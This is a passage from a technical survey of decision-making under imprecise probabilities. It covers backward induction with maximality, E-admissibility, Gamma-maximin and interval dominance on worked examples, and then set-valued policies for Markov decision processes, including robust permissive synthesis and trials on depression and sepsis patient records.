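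where $E_0$ is the expectation under $P_0$ and $1_A$ equals 1 if $A$ happens and 0 otherwise. The free tenth now lands on the worst state inside $A$. That also makes $A$ more probable, which is why $\varepsilon$ appears in the denominator.

After a forecast of rain, taking the waterproof gains 5 compared with leaving it behind if it rains, and loses 5 if it stays dry. The price of the newspaper cancels because the walker has already paid it. Under the reference distribution, this branch has probability 0.6 and the chance of rain on it is 0.7, so $E_0[X1_A]$ is 0.6 × (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5) = 1.2. The lower expectation of the gain is (0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 5) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1) = 0.58 / 0.64, or about 0.91, which is positive, so the walker should take the waterproof. After a dry forecast, the same calculation for leaving it behind gives 0.58 / 0.46, or about 1.26, so the walker should leave it. Of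 the four plans that include buying the newspaper, only following the forecast remains.

Without the newspaper, the two choices have equal expected utility under the reference distribution. The lower expectation of the gain from switching is −0.5 in either direction, so neither choice is eliminated.

Three plans now reach the root. The smallest lead of following the forecast over always taking the waterproof is 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 5 − $c$ = 0.58 − $c$, and the smallest lead in the other direction is $c$ − 1.58. Comparing following the forecast with always leaving the waterproof gives the same two figures. The walker should therefore buy the newspaper and follow its forecast if the price is below 0.58. If the price is above 1.58, the walker should not buy it, and whether to take the waterproof stays undecided. Between the two prices, all three plans are maximal.

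For small values of $\varepsilon$ the two thresholds are $1.2(1-\varepsilon) \pm 5\varepsilon$, and both equal 1.2 when $\varepsilon$ is zero. E-admissibility gives a slightly narrower range, because a single distribution has to support the newspaper plan against both rivals. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the free tenth of the probability can raise the plan's lead over either rival by 0.5, but not over both at once. Splitting it evenly raises each lead by 0.25, so the newspaper plan is E-admissible only up to a price of 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.25 = 1.33.

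| Price of the newspaper | Reference distribution alone | E-admissibility | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.58 | Buy and follow | Buy and follow | Buy and follow |
| 0.58 to 1.2 | Buy and follow | All three plans | All three plans |
| 1.2 to 1.33 | Either plan without the newspaper | All three plans | All three plans |
| 1.33 to 1.58 | Either plan without the newspaper | Either plan without the newspaper | All three plans |
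| Above 1.58 | Either plan without the newspaper | Either plan without the newspaper | Either plan without the newspaper |

At a price of 1, the walker should buy the newspaper under the single distribution, while both set-based rules allow either buying or not buying. Under all three, a walker who buys the newspaper should follow it.

With more contamination, the early steps remove fewer plans. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ the numerator at both forecast nodes is 0.75 × 1.2 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.35, so neither choice drops out after either forecast, and all four newspaper plans remain. Huntley and Troffaes also apply the rule at chance nodes, which helps here. Just before the forecast arrives, following it beats doing the opposite by at least 0.75 × 2.4 − 0.25 × 5 = 0.55, so the contrary plan drops out. The method they build on, by Kikuti and others, applies the rule only at decision nodes, so it would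 carry all four plans to the root and reach the same answer there with more comparisons.

### When working backwards gives the right set

For this tree, both methods find the same maximal plans at every price. Huntley and Troffaes' backward induction theorem identifies the rules for which this happens in every tree. It covers any rule that picks options from a list, whether or not the rule uses probabilities, and it requires four properties. In plain terms they are:

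- If two options pay the same in every state that is still possible, the rule keeps both or neither.
- Removing rejected options from a list does not change the verdict on the options that remain.
- An option that the rule rejects from a short list stays rejected when the list grows.
- If the rule rejects a partial plan after some event, then before the event it also rejects the longer plan containing it, when the alternatives differ only in what they do after that event.

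(The exact version of the first property has an exception for cases that cannot arise in a tree solution.) The properties are necessary as well as sufficient, so for any rule that lacks one of them, backward induction and listing disagree on at least one tree.

All four admissibility rules have the first three properties, but only some have the last. Maximality has it because an advantage after an event carries over to the time before it. Suppose that, once the event has happened, one partial plan beats another by at least $m$ under every distribution. Before the event, switching to the better partial plan changes nothing if the event doesn't happen, and gains at least $m$ on average if it does. The overall expected gain is therefore at least $m$ times the event's lowest probability. For the walker, the lead after a forecast of rain is 0.91 and the forecast's lowest probability is 0.54, so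 the lead beforehand is at least 0.49. (The exact figure is 0.58.) If the event's lowest probability is zero, the property can fail, as it can for ordinary expected utility when an event has probability zero.

Working backwards through the tree also finds the E-admissible plans. A plan is E-admissible if it maximises expected utility under at least one of the distributions, and working backwards finds the plans that do so under each one. The admissible set is the union of these plans.

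Gamma-maximin lacks the property because the worst case for a whole plan need not combine the worst cases of its parts. *Dynamic Programming for Deterministic Discrete-Time Systems with Uncertain Gain* (De Cooman and Troffaes, 2005) shows this with a system that first earns 2 in one state and 0 in the other, and then has a choice between two continuations. The first pays 0 and −1 in the two states, and the second pays −2 and 0. Nothing is known about which state is true. The first continuation has the better worst case on its own, −1 against −2. But with the earlier earnings included, the first gives totals of 2 and −1, while the second gives 0 and 0, because it loses money only in the state where the earlier earnings cover the loss. Backward induction discards the second continuation, so the plan it finds has a worst case of −1 when 0 was available.

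Backward induction with Gamma-maximin can return a plan whose lower expectation is far below the best available, even though Gamma-maximin is meant to maximize lower expectation. Kikuti and colleagues tested a planning model with eleven yes-or-no actions, where success has a value of 1,000 and failure a value of −500. Backward induction with Gamma-maximin returned a plan with a lower expectation of −55.28, while the only plan that E-admissibility returned had a lower expectation of 68.97.

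Interval dominance fails in a different way. In another of de Cooman and Troffaes' examples, the earlier earnings are again 2 and 0, but one continuation pays 0 in both states and the other pays −1 in both. Interval dominance rejects the second continuation when applied to the continuations alone, but keeps both when applied to whole plans, even though the first plan earns exactly 1 more in each state. The earlier earnings, which both plans share, widen both intervals, so the first plan's totals of 2 and 0 overlap with the second's totals of 1 and −1.

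This makes interval dominance unreliable as a final rule for trees but useful as a first filter. Huntley and Troffaes prove that backward induction with interval dominance never loses a maximal plan. A planner can run the cheap test at every node and then apply maximality or E-admissibility once to whatever reaches the root, and the result is exact. In the lake district at a price of 0.5, the filter does all the work at the forecast nodes, though only just. Leaving out the price, which is the same on both sides, taking the waterproof after a forecast of rain is worth at least 11.27 and leaving it at most 11.14. After a dry forecast, leaving it is worth at least 14.39 and taking it at most 14.22. At the root the filter is no help:

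| Plan at a price of 0.5 | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the newspaper and follow it | 12.33 | 13.83 |
| No newspaper, take the waterproof | 12.25 | 12.75 |
| No newspaper, leave the waterproof | 11.75 | 13.25 |

All three intervals overlap. Maximality then removes the two plans without the newspaper, since the price is below 0.58. A similar shortcut finds the E-admissible plans by applying maximality backwards through the tree and then testing the remaining plans for E-admissibility at the root.

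### The oil wildcatter

A larger example is a standard textbook problem about an oil prospector. In units of $10,000, drilling costs 7 and returns 0, 12 or 27, for a net result of −7, 5 or 20. The prospector can first pay 1 unit to test the site, which gives a bad, middling or good result. There are ten plans, two without the test and eight with it. Huntley and Troffaes give intervals for the probabilities of the test results and of the site's richness given each result.

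After a bad test result, the worst distribution gives probability 0.653 to a dry site, 0.222 to a middling one and 0.125 to a rich one. Drilling is then worth −7 × 0.653 + 5 × 0.222 + 20 × 0.125 = −0.961. Under the most favourable distribution it is worth 1.151, so drilling and walking away are both admissible. Drilling is worth at least 4.754 after a middling result and at least 10.073 after a good one, so the wildcatter should drill in both cases. Without the test, drilling is worth at least 5.85.

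Two plans that use the test remain, and they differ only after a bad result. The first drills whatever the result, so the test doesn't affect the decision, and drilling without it is better by exactly 1. The second drills unless the result is bad. Not drilling after a bad result saves at most 0.961 times the highest probability of that result, 0.222, which is 0.213, or about $2,100, while the test costs $10,000. Drilling without testing is therefore the only maximal plan, and since every E-admissible plan is maximal, it is also the only E-admissible plan.

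So imprecise probabilities don't always leave the planner with a choice to make, even where a decision inside the tree stays open. The analysis doesn't settle whether the wildcatter should drill after a bad test, but the wildcatter doesn't need to know. Backward induction compared at most three plans at a time instead of ten. Huntley and Troffaes reached a different answer from an earlier paper that used the same example. They had tightened some of that paper's intervals, which were not consistent with one another, but they could not find out why the answers differed because the earlier calculations were unpublished. This is a reason for anyone using these methods to publish the constraints and the intermediate sets along with the answer.

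### Linear and multilinear problems

With a contamination model, the planner can compute lower expectations from a formula. With other credal sets, the planner has to search for the least favourable distribution, and how hard this is depends on how the evidence constrains the tree.

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. If the newspaper predicts rain with probability $s$, and rain follows that forecast with probability $a$, then the path through both has probability $sa$. When both numbers are uncertain, the planner has to optimise a sum of products of unknowns, a multilinear problem that is much harder than a linear one.

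A change of variables sometimes removes the products. Write $r$ for $sa$, the probability of the whole path. If the evidence puts $a$ between 0.6 and 0.8, then

$$0.6\,s \le r \le 0.8\,s,$$

which is linear in $s$ and $r$. This is why the planner can keep the problem linear by giving each chance node its own separate bounds. The change of variables fails if one unknown appears in several places, for example if the same unknown accuracy governs two forecasts. Tying those branches together brings the products back.

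Treating linked probabilities as separate avoids this, but may leave too many plans for the answer to be useful. In a tree with twelve plans, adapted from Seidenfeld, the same event appears at several nodes and has one unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. Interval dominance keeps seven plans, maximality five and E-admissibility three. When Kikuti and colleagues let that probability vary separately at each node, all three rules kept eleven.

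Linear problems can also become very large. The program has one variable for each combination of events. If every chance node involves a different event, a tree with five levels of chance nodes has 31 events and more than two billion combinations. For such cases, Kikuti and colleagues suggest column generation, which adds variables to the program only when they could improve the solution.

Passing back only an interval of expected utility from each node loses information that the planner needs for maximality and E-admissibility, because the intervals don't show which values occur under the same distribution. Kikuti and colleagues give a tree with four plans, two of which are worse than another plan under every distribution, although all four intervals overlap. When the constraints are separate, intervals are enough to carry out backward induction with Gamma-maximin and interval dominance,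 because those rules use only the ends of the intervals. For these two rules, however, backward induction may give a different answer from listing the plans.

### Running times

Kikuti and colleagues timed the basic step, which is finding the lower expectation of one plan, on randomly generated trees. The linear version ran quickly with up to ten events. The multilinear version took minutes with five events and often failed to converge. They used a computer with two dual-core processors and 4 gigabytes of memory, so the times would be shorter today, but hardware alone does not explain the gap between the two versions.

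Kikuti and colleagues also timed the complete search on a problem about raising a pig. A vet tests the pig once a month for three months, and after each test the breeder decides whether to pay 100 kroner for an injection. A healthy pig sells for 1,000 kroner and a sick one for 300. Only the probability that the pig is ill at the start is imprecise. They represented the problem as an influence diagram, a compact graph that doesn't show every path, but the search still works backwards and keeps sets of partial plans. By the third decision, there are 32 possible histories of tests and injections.

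| Rule | Plans kept, initial chance 0.1 to 0.2 | Time | Plans kept, initial chance 0 to 0.5 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | 1 | 10.2 s | 1 | 16.5 s |
| Interval dominance | 16 | 90.0 s | did not finish | – |
| Maximality | 2 | 17.6 s | did not finish | – |
| E-admissibility | 2 | 23.6 s | 7 | 584.6 s |

Interval dominance takes the least computation to test for a single decision, but it was the slowest rule here with the narrow interval. With the wide interval, only E-admissibility and Gamma-maximin finished. A rule that keeps too many partial plans adds work at every earlier node, because the planner has to combine the surviving plans. Three decision nodes after the same chance node, each with two surviving plans, give eight combinations. Interval dominance also needed exact upper and lower expectations, while the other two set-valued rules could often use a fast approximate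 solver.

The computation was much faster when the breeder remembered only the latest test result. With the wide interval, E-admissibility took 4.1 seconds, maximality 3.8 and interval dominance 23.4. But this restriction excludes every plan that depends on earlier results, including some that might be better. The times also come from one problem with one uncertain probability, so they are better evidence of how computing time grows than of how large a tree can be solved.

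### Dynamic programming with uncertain gains

Dynamic programming applies backward induction to systems that move through states over time. Different routes often lead to the same state, so a planner can solve the problem from that state once instead of once for every route into it. De Cooman and Troffaes asked when this still works if the movements are known but the gains are uncertain. They objected that earlier extensions of the method to imprecise probabilities had not checked whether the resulting paths were optimal in any stated sense.

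They found two conditions. The first is Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires the remainder of an optimal path to be optimal from the state where it begins. The second is that removing non-optimal paths must not change which of the others are optimal. With a single distribution, the second condition obviously holds and need not be stated. Maximality and E-admissibility satisfy both conditions, given a technical condition that holds for any finite set of paths. Gamma-maximin satisfies them in special cases, for instance when the uncertainty at each stage is independent of the rest, so that the lower expectations of the stages add up.

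The example is an investor dividing a sum between two companies. Each unit invested in the first company becomes $1 + g_0 + e$, and each unit invested in the second becomes $1 + g_1 + e$, where $e$ is the effect of the wider economy on both. The investor knows only that $g_0$ lies between 0 and 0.3, $g_1$ between 0.1 and 0.2, and $e$ between −0.1 and 0.2. Money left uninvested shrinks to between 0.85 and 0.95 of its value.

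The planner begins with the second company. A unit invested there becomes at least 1, and a unit held back becomes at most 0.95, so everything left over from the first company should go into the second. At the earlier step, moving a unit from the second company to the first changes the outcome by $g_0 - g_1$, which could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2. Because $e$ affects both companies equally, it does not affect this comparison. The investor should therefore invest all the money, but the evidence does not determine how to divide it. With $n$ companies, this approach replaces one $n$-dimensional problem with $n$ one-dimensional problems.

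Some sequences can be split further into decisions that the planner can judge one at a time. Shirota Filho, Troffaes and Huntley (2009), in *Solving act-state independent imprecise decision processes*, explain that this requires a rule under which a plan is admissible over the whole sequence exactly when each of its steps is admissible at its own stage. Maximality and E-admissibility have this property if all lower probabilities are positive and the credal sets at different points vary separately. The walker with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ shows why separate variation matters, since either choice is admissible after each forecast but the contrary plan is not.

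Suppose a gambler makes ten bets on tosses of a coin of unknown bias and learns from each toss. The bets can depend on 1,023 possible histories, so there are $2^{1023}$ plans. If the property holds and only the numbers of heads and tails matter, 55 comparisons between heads and tails are enough to solve the problem. Shirota Filho and colleagues had to assume that decisions do not influence the events. This is true of bets on a coin, but most treatment plans cannot use the simplification because a medical treatment is meant to change what happens next.

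### Planning observations

In all these problems, working with a set of distributions takes more computation than working with a single one. Cozman and Krotkov report what they call a surprising exception, the problem of the robot that identifies a material by striking it.

A Bayesian planner with one distribution has to find the boundary between stopping and continuing. At each point it checks, it compares the expected loss of deciding now with that of another strike, which is an average over all the sounds the strike might produce. Locating the boundary more precisely takes more of these comparisons. The set-based planner can stop searching once it has located the boundary to within the width of its credal set, which is about $10/(1+4n)$ after $n$ strikes, or 2 after the first.

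Suppose the boundary lies in an interval of length 10 and the planner finds it by repeated halving. Locating it to within 2 takes three halvings and locating it to within 0.001 takes fourteen, so accepting the coarser tolerance could save eleven. A Bayesian could also stop after three, but a single distribution gives no reason to choose one tolerance over another, whereas the width of the credal set does.

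In the pig example, by contrast, a wider range of probabilities made the search much slower. The breeder's planner carries every surviving partial plan back to the start, and more of them survive when the credal set is wider. The robot needs only one defensible action at a time, so it never has to build all the combinations.

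## Computing sets of allowed actions when decisions repeat

The pig breeder made only three decisions, yet the search could not be completed under two of the four rules when the range of probabilities was wide. When decisions repeat with no fixed end, there may be no last decision from which a planner can work backward with lists of partial plans. The usual alternative is a set-valued policy, which lists the allowed actions in each state. The planner looks for sets that leave plenty of choice but still guarantee a minimum value, whichever allowed actions the user picks.

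### The worst case over a set

Write $\Pi(s)$ for the set of actions allowed in state $s$. Milani Fard and Pineau define the worst-case value of the policy by

$$V^{\Pi}(s)=\min_{a\in\Pi(s)}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V^{\Pi}(s')\Big].$$

This is the Bellman equation for the best plan, except that it takes the minimum over the allowed actions instead of the maximum over all actions. The minimum applies again at every later state.

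Computing this value is no harder than ordinary planning. The planner deletes the forbidden actions, reverses the sign of every reward and solves for the best plan, which is the worst plan the set allows under the original rewards.

A set is near-optimal with slack $\delta$ if $V^{\Pi}(s)\ge(1-\delta)V^*(s)$ in every state, where $V^*$ is the value of the best plan. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, prefer this proportional slack to a fixed one. A fixed loss that hardly matters to a patient with good prospects may be a large share of the best value a very sick patient can expect. Proportional slack makes sense only if the values are not negative.

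### Why nearly best actions can be unsafe together

A simple way to build a set of allowed actions is to compute $V^*$ and allow every action whose value is within the slack of $V^*$, assuming that the user follows the best plan afterwards. Suppose a task has two actions. Finishing now is worth 100, and waiting gives no reward and leaves the task unchanged. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting one step and then finishing is worth 99. If the slack is 5 per cent, both actions exceed the minimum of 95, so the planner allows both.

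A user who waits on every visit never finishes and gets 0. The Bellman equation for the set gives the same value, because 0 is the only solution of $V^{\Pi}=\min(100,\,0.99\,V^{\Pi})$. The test was wrong because it counted the wait as a single departure from the best plan, when the set permits waiting on every visit. Five waits leave 95.1, which is still acceptable, but six leave 94.1, which is too low. A controller that tracked how much value earlier waits had lost could allow the first five. A set-valued policy allows the same actions on every visit to a state, so it has to forbid waiting altogether.

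The size of the possible loss follows from a short argument. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ once and following the best plan afterwards, and suppose that every allowed action satisfies $V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)\le d$. If $a$ is the least favourable allowed action, then

$$V^*(s)-V^{\Pi}(s)=\big[V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)\big]+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\big[V^*(s')-V^{\Pi}(s')\big].$$

The first bracket is the loss from this step and is at most $d$. The sum is the average loss still to come. If $G$ is the largest total loss from any state, then $G\le d+\gamma G$, and therefore

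$$G\le\frac{d}{1-\gamma}.$$

Tang and colleagues prove this bound. (One line of their proof states the inequality between $V^*$ and $V^{\Pi}$ the wrong way round, but the rest does not depend on it.)

The user loses 1 with each wait, so the bound is 1/0.01 = 100. Waiting forever loses exactly this much, so no smaller general bound is possible. To guarantee a total loss of at most 5 in this way, the planner could allow only actions that lose 0.05 or less per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier falls from 100 to 10, and in a process that ends after $n$ steps, the total loss is at most $nd$. The bound is often higher than the actual worst-case loss, because few problems let the user lose the full $d$ at every step. A planner that computes the worst-case value directly can therefore usually allow more actions.

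### Finding the largest safe set

Milani Fard and Pineau start from a conservative set, which assumes that the user will lose the whole slack later on. It allows an action only if

$$R(s,a)+\gamma(1-\delta)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')\ge(1-\delta)V^*(s).$$

Such a set is always safe, but it can be very small. Rearranging the condition gives

$$V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)\le\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,R(s,a),$$

so an action may fall short of the best only in proportion to its immediate reward. Waiting has no immediate reward, so the conservative set excludes it. The same happens to useful alternatives when the reward comes only at the end, as survival does. Before the last step, the conservative set then admits nothing but exact ties.

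Larger sets exist, but adding an action in one state can use up the slack needed to add one in another. For example, the walker who insisted on at least 12 − c could keep the choice open after one forecast or the other, but not after both. There are then two safe sets to which nothing can be added, and the planner needs a criterion for choosing between them. Milani Fard and Pineau choose the set with the most allowed actions, summed over all states. They also suggest maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the set sizes, which spreads the choice more evenly across states, but their algorithms use the count.

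Their first algorithm is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The variable $y_{s,a}$ is 1 if the set allows action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 if it does not. The program maximises the number of ones subject to

$$V(s)\ge(1-\delta)V^*(s),\qquad \sum_a y_{s,a}\ge1,$$

$$V(s)\le R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V(s')+M(1-y_{s,a}).$$

The first constraint enforces the slack, and the second leaves the user at least one action in every state. The third keeps $V(s)$ no higher than the value of each allowed action. For a forbidden action, the large constant $M$ makes this constraint too loose to have any effect. Among sets of equal size, the program selects those with higher worst-case values.

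The second algorithm searches for the largest set by adding actions to the conservative set one at a time. Allowing another action can never raise the worst-case value, so if a set breaks the limit, every set containing it does too, and the algorithm abandons that branch. If no state can occur twice, the search can go faster by trying only the best remaining action in each state.

The running time of both algorithms grows exponentially with the number of state–action pairs. On small random problems, the search's running time grew more slowly than the mixed-integer program's, and Milani Fard and Pineau judged the search practical for a few hundred pairs. The search took longer as the slack increased, while the mixed-integer program's running time stayed roughly constant.

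### Learning the sets without a model

Milani Fard and Pineau's algorithms need the transition probabilities. Tang and colleagues learn the sets from observed transitions instead. Their method first needs an estimate of $V^*$, which it can get from Q-learning, a standard way to estimate the value of each action from experience. It then looks for sets that satisfy

$$\Pi(s)=\{a: Q^{\Pi}(s,a)\ge(1-\delta)V^*(s)\},$$

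where $Q^{\Pi}(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ now and the least favourable allowed actions later. After each observed move to a state $s'$, the algorithm forms a temporary set for $s'$ from its current estimates. It adds the observed reward to the discounted value of the worst action in that set, and moves its estimate for the previous action towards the total. If the temporary set is empty, it uses the best action instead.

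Sometimes no set satisfies the condition, as in the waiting example. If the set contains only finishing, waiting once is worth 99, so waiting belongs in the set. But if waiting is included, the worst case is 0, so it does not belong. The estimates can alternate between these two cases. Tang and colleagues give a similar example with two states, a discount factor of 0.9 and a slack of 20 per cent.

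Tang and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative and no state can recur, exactly one solution exists and the algorithm converges to it. The first part of the proof works backwards from later states. If the sets in all later states keep at least $1-\delta$ of the best value, then so does the best action in the present state, so the present set cannot be empty. Where states do recur, they suggest adding the visit number to the state, so that each visit counts as a different state.

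This makes the waiting problem solvable but exposes a weakness in counting allowed actions. Suppose the task allows at most five waits. Working backwards, the planner finds worst-case values of 99, 98, 97, 96.1 and 95.1, and can allow all five. If the task allows six, the planner again allows the last five, but the worst-case value at the first decision is 94.1, so it must forbid waiting there. The user then has to finish at once and never reaches the five later states in which waiting is allowed. Forbidding only the sixth wait would be just as safe and would allow the same number of actions, but the user could use them.

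Tang and colleagues' experiments included small grids and chains of states. On a five-state chain where actions only led forward, the method found sets as large as the mixed-integer program's at most settings, but at a slack of 3 per cent it averaged 2 actions per state, compared with the program's 2.25. On a chain where two of the four actions led backwards, it matched the program at slacks up to 10 per cent but did not converge at 20 per cent.

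The simpler rules were also tested on an eight-by-eight grid. The obvious rule, which assumes the best plan afterwards, broke the limit at slacks below 4 per cent but allowed only slightly more actions. The conservative rule found no alternatives. That fits the rearranged condition above, since the immediate rewards in the grid were between 0.001 and 0.004, while the reward for reaching the goal was 1.

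### Penalties for forbidden actions

Engineers often have a fixed requirement instead of a slack relative to the best plan. A robot may have to reach its destination with a probability of at least 0.95, or within an average of five moves. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) compute sets of allowed actions, called multi-strategies, that meet such a requirement whichever allowed action the controller takes. Their models are games in which the environment also makes choices, so the requirement must be met whatever the environment does.

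In the paper's example, a robot moves between four locations while a second robot may get in its way. The fastest strategy reaches the goal in 3.5 moves on average. If the average must be at most 5 moves, the planner can allow both directions at the start and forbid only one move, going back north from the third location.

The user assigns a penalty to forbidding each action, and the planner minimises the total. This gives the user more control than counting forbidden actions. In the task with six possible waits, a penalty of 2 for forbidding the first wait and 1 for each of the others would make the planner forbid a later one. Static penalties are added up over all states, even those the controller is unlikely to reach. Dynamic penalties are added each time the controller meets a restriction, so a restriction in a state that rarely occurs adds little. The total can be infinite if the controller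 keeps meeting the same restriction.

Forbidding an action only some of the time can reduce the penalty. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, another gives 0, and the average reward must be at least 0.5. A fixed set must always forbid the second action, at a penalty of 1. A randomised multi-strategy can toss a coin, offering only the first action on heads and both on tails. The worst-case average reward and the average penalty are then both 0.5. Dräger and colleagues prove that finding the least penalty is NP-hard, with or without randomisation, so an algorithm that is fast on every problem is unlikely to exist. The proof starts from the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items within a weight limit. Penalties represent the items' weights and rewards represent their values, so the weight limit becomes a limit on the total penalty.

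For fixed sets, Dräger and colleagues' mixed-integer program resembles Milani Fard and Pineau's but needs extra variables because it has no discounting. The constraint for waiting therefore becomes $V\le V$, which holds for any $V$, so the program could assign endless waiting the full value of 100. The extra variables prevent this by requiring every state with a positive value to have a path towards an actual reward. The solver finds better solutions as it runs, and every intermediate solution meets the requirement, so a controller that has to replan quickly can stop the solver early and accept a smaller set.

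The guarantee applies only to the value at the initial state, whereas Milani Fard and Pineau's slack applies in every state. If the controller reaches a state with probability 0.01, allowing an action there that loses 100 lowers the initial value by only 1, so the planner may accept it. That may be reasonable for a delivery robot, but it is harder to justify in medical treatment, where a patient who reaches the unlikely state bears the full loss.

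### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

All these guarantees assume that the transition probabilities are exact. Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, give each probability an interval. The resulting model, an interval Markov decision process, represents every combination of transition probabilities that lies within the intervals. The sets must meet the requirement for every allowed choice and every such combination, so each step now has two minimums:

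$$V(s)\le\min_{a\in\Pi(s)}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s'),$$

where $\mathcal P(s,a)$ contains the distributions that respect the intervals for action $a$ in state $s$. The value here is the probability of reaching a target, which is 1 in the target states, and a version for expected rewards adds the immediate reward.

In a small robot example, a fast action reaches the goal with a probability of about 0.78 and otherwise fails. A medium action is safer but has to succeed twice. If each probability lies in an interval of ±0.1 around its estimate, the fast action has a worst case of 0.68, so it meets a requirement of 0.65, but the medium action does not. The planner can allow both if the interval shrinks to ±0.05 or the requirement drops to 0.6.

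Huynh and colleagues compare two mixed-integer programs that maximise the number of allowed actions. The first has one constraint for each extreme distribution, because the lowest value over the intervals always occurs at one of them. The number of extreme distributions can grow exponentially with the number of states an action may lead to. The second program replaces the minimisation over the intervals with its dual, an equivalent maximisation with one variable for each bound on a probability. It uses more variables in small problems, but its size grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions.

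The tests covered aircraft collision avoidance, a semi-autonomous vehicle, a grid with obstacles and a warehouse robot. The table gives the largest instance of each. The shares refer to the states where the controller has a choice, and the time for a single policy comes from a standard robust method.

| Problem | States | Actions allowed by one policy | Actions allowed by the set | Single policy | Set, extreme distributions | Set, dual |
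|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 640 | 26.2% | 99.3% | 0.04 s | 145.4 s | 4.3 s |
| Vehicle | 567 | 33.3% | 97.5% | 0.04 s | 2,564.7 s | 4,030.2 s |
| Obstacles | 113,036 | 24.1% | 74.1% | 468.0 s | 3.2 s | 14.8 s |
| Warehouse | 11,012 | 50.0% | 99.98% | 10.2 s | 0.7 s | 3.0 s |

In the aircraft problem, where actions can lead to many states, the dual program had about 60,000 constraints and the other program had 2.8 million. In the other problems, the first program was faster. The number of states is a poor predictor of difficulty. The vehicle model, with only 567 states, took more than 40 minutes with either program, while the obstacle model, with 113,036 states, took seconds. The published counts imply that only 28 states in the obstacle model offer any choice, compared with 488 in the vehicle model. The obstacle model's result is therefore weak evidence that the method would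 handle a model of that size in which most states offer a choice.

The high shares also depend on the requirements, because a planner can allow 99 per cent of the actions only when nearly all of them are harmless for the stated purpose. A stricter requirement would rule out more actions. Huynh and colleagues let every interval vary separately. If the errors share a cause, the guarantee still holds, but the planner may forbid safe actions.

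### Early tests on patient records

Milani Fard and Pineau applied their search to data from a depression treatment trial with more than 4,000 patients and up to four treatment steps. They described each patient by the current step and one of four ranges of a symptom score, and estimated the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies. With 19 treatments, this gave 304 state–action pairs, too many for their mixed-integer program. They defined value as the chance of remission. The table shows how many treatments the sets allowed at the second step.

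| Slack | Mildest symptoms | Second range | Third range | Most severe | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 s |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 s |
| 1.5% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12.3 s |
| 2% | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 118.7 s |

A doctor could read the table from the top when relying mainly on the model and from the bottom when relying more on personal judgement. But the slack is much smaller than the likely sampling error. If the chance of remission is 0.5, a slack of 2 per cent is 0.01, while the 95 per cent interval from 400 patients on one treatment would run from about 0.45 to 0.55. The guarantee holds in the estimated model, and a treatment that the search excluded might well be the best one. This test shows that the search can handle a problem of this size, not that patients would do better with the sets. (Milani Fard and Pineau tested the sets with human users only on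 a web-navigation game.)

Tang and colleagues used intensive-care records of 20,940 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They grouped the patients' measurements into 750 states, each covering four hours of care. The 25 actions combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was 100 for surviving and −100 for dying in hospital. With a slack of 5 per cent, half of the states had more than one allowed action, and patients in better condition had more allowed actions on average.

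Tang and colleagues estimated from existing records, not from a trial, how patients would have fared if doctors had followed these sets. They reweighted the records of patients whose doctors had made similar choices.

| Policy | First estimator | Second estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated best policy | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Sets with a slack of 5% | 84.3 | 89.7 |

The observed average under the doctors' own decisions was 73.1. The sets lose about 8 per cent relative to the best policy on the first estimator and 3 per cent on the second. The calculation spread 99 per cent of the probability over the allowed actions instead of always taking the least favourable one, so these figures do not test the worst-case guarantee. The proof does not cover this problem either, since states can recur and some rewards are negative.

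There is reason to be cautious about these estimates. Ignoring discounting, 73.1 corresponds to a survival rate of about 87 per cent and 91.6 to one of about 96 per cent, so a change in doses alone would have to cut deaths by more than two thirds. More likely, some of the gain comes from errors in the learned values, or from facts about the patients that influenced the doctors but are missing from the 750 states. Oddly, the sets also paired very high doses of both treatments with no treatment, as nearly equivalent choices. Tang and colleagues suggest that some patients were so ill that neither choice made much difference. Another possibility is that one state mixed patients who needed the highest doses with patients who needed none. It is impossible to tell from the records which explanation is right.

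### Guarantees that allow for limited data

The depression study left open how to build sets when the data cannot identify the best treatment. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for a single treatment choice. Its first method computes a confidence interval for each treatment's expected outcome in patients with given characteristics. It then applies interval dominance to these intervals, keeping every treatment whose upper limit is at least as high as the highest lower limit. If the intervals are valid, the set contains at least one best treatment with a chosen minimum probability, such as 90 per cent, for each type of patient, but valid intervals are hard to obtain with flexible models.

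The second method uses conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from past errors so that the sets omit the right answer no more often than a chosen rate. Each patient received only one treatment, so the right answer is unknown. The method therefore uses an existing algorithm to estimate the best treatment for each patient, and scores each treatment by how far its estimated outcome falls behind the best alternative. It can replace a share of the estimated best treatments with random ones to allow for errors, which usually makes the sets larger. The guarantee covers only the average over patients, and it requires a large enough share of random treatments. The required share depends on unknown quantities, so a planner who fixes the share in advance has no formal guarantee.

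Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues simulated four treatments, two of which were equally good for some patients while a third was best for the others.

| Method | Average number of treatments | Contains a best treatment | Contains every best treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals, linear model | 1.62 | 97% | 92% |
| Confidence intervals, random forest | 2.64 | 100% | 100% |
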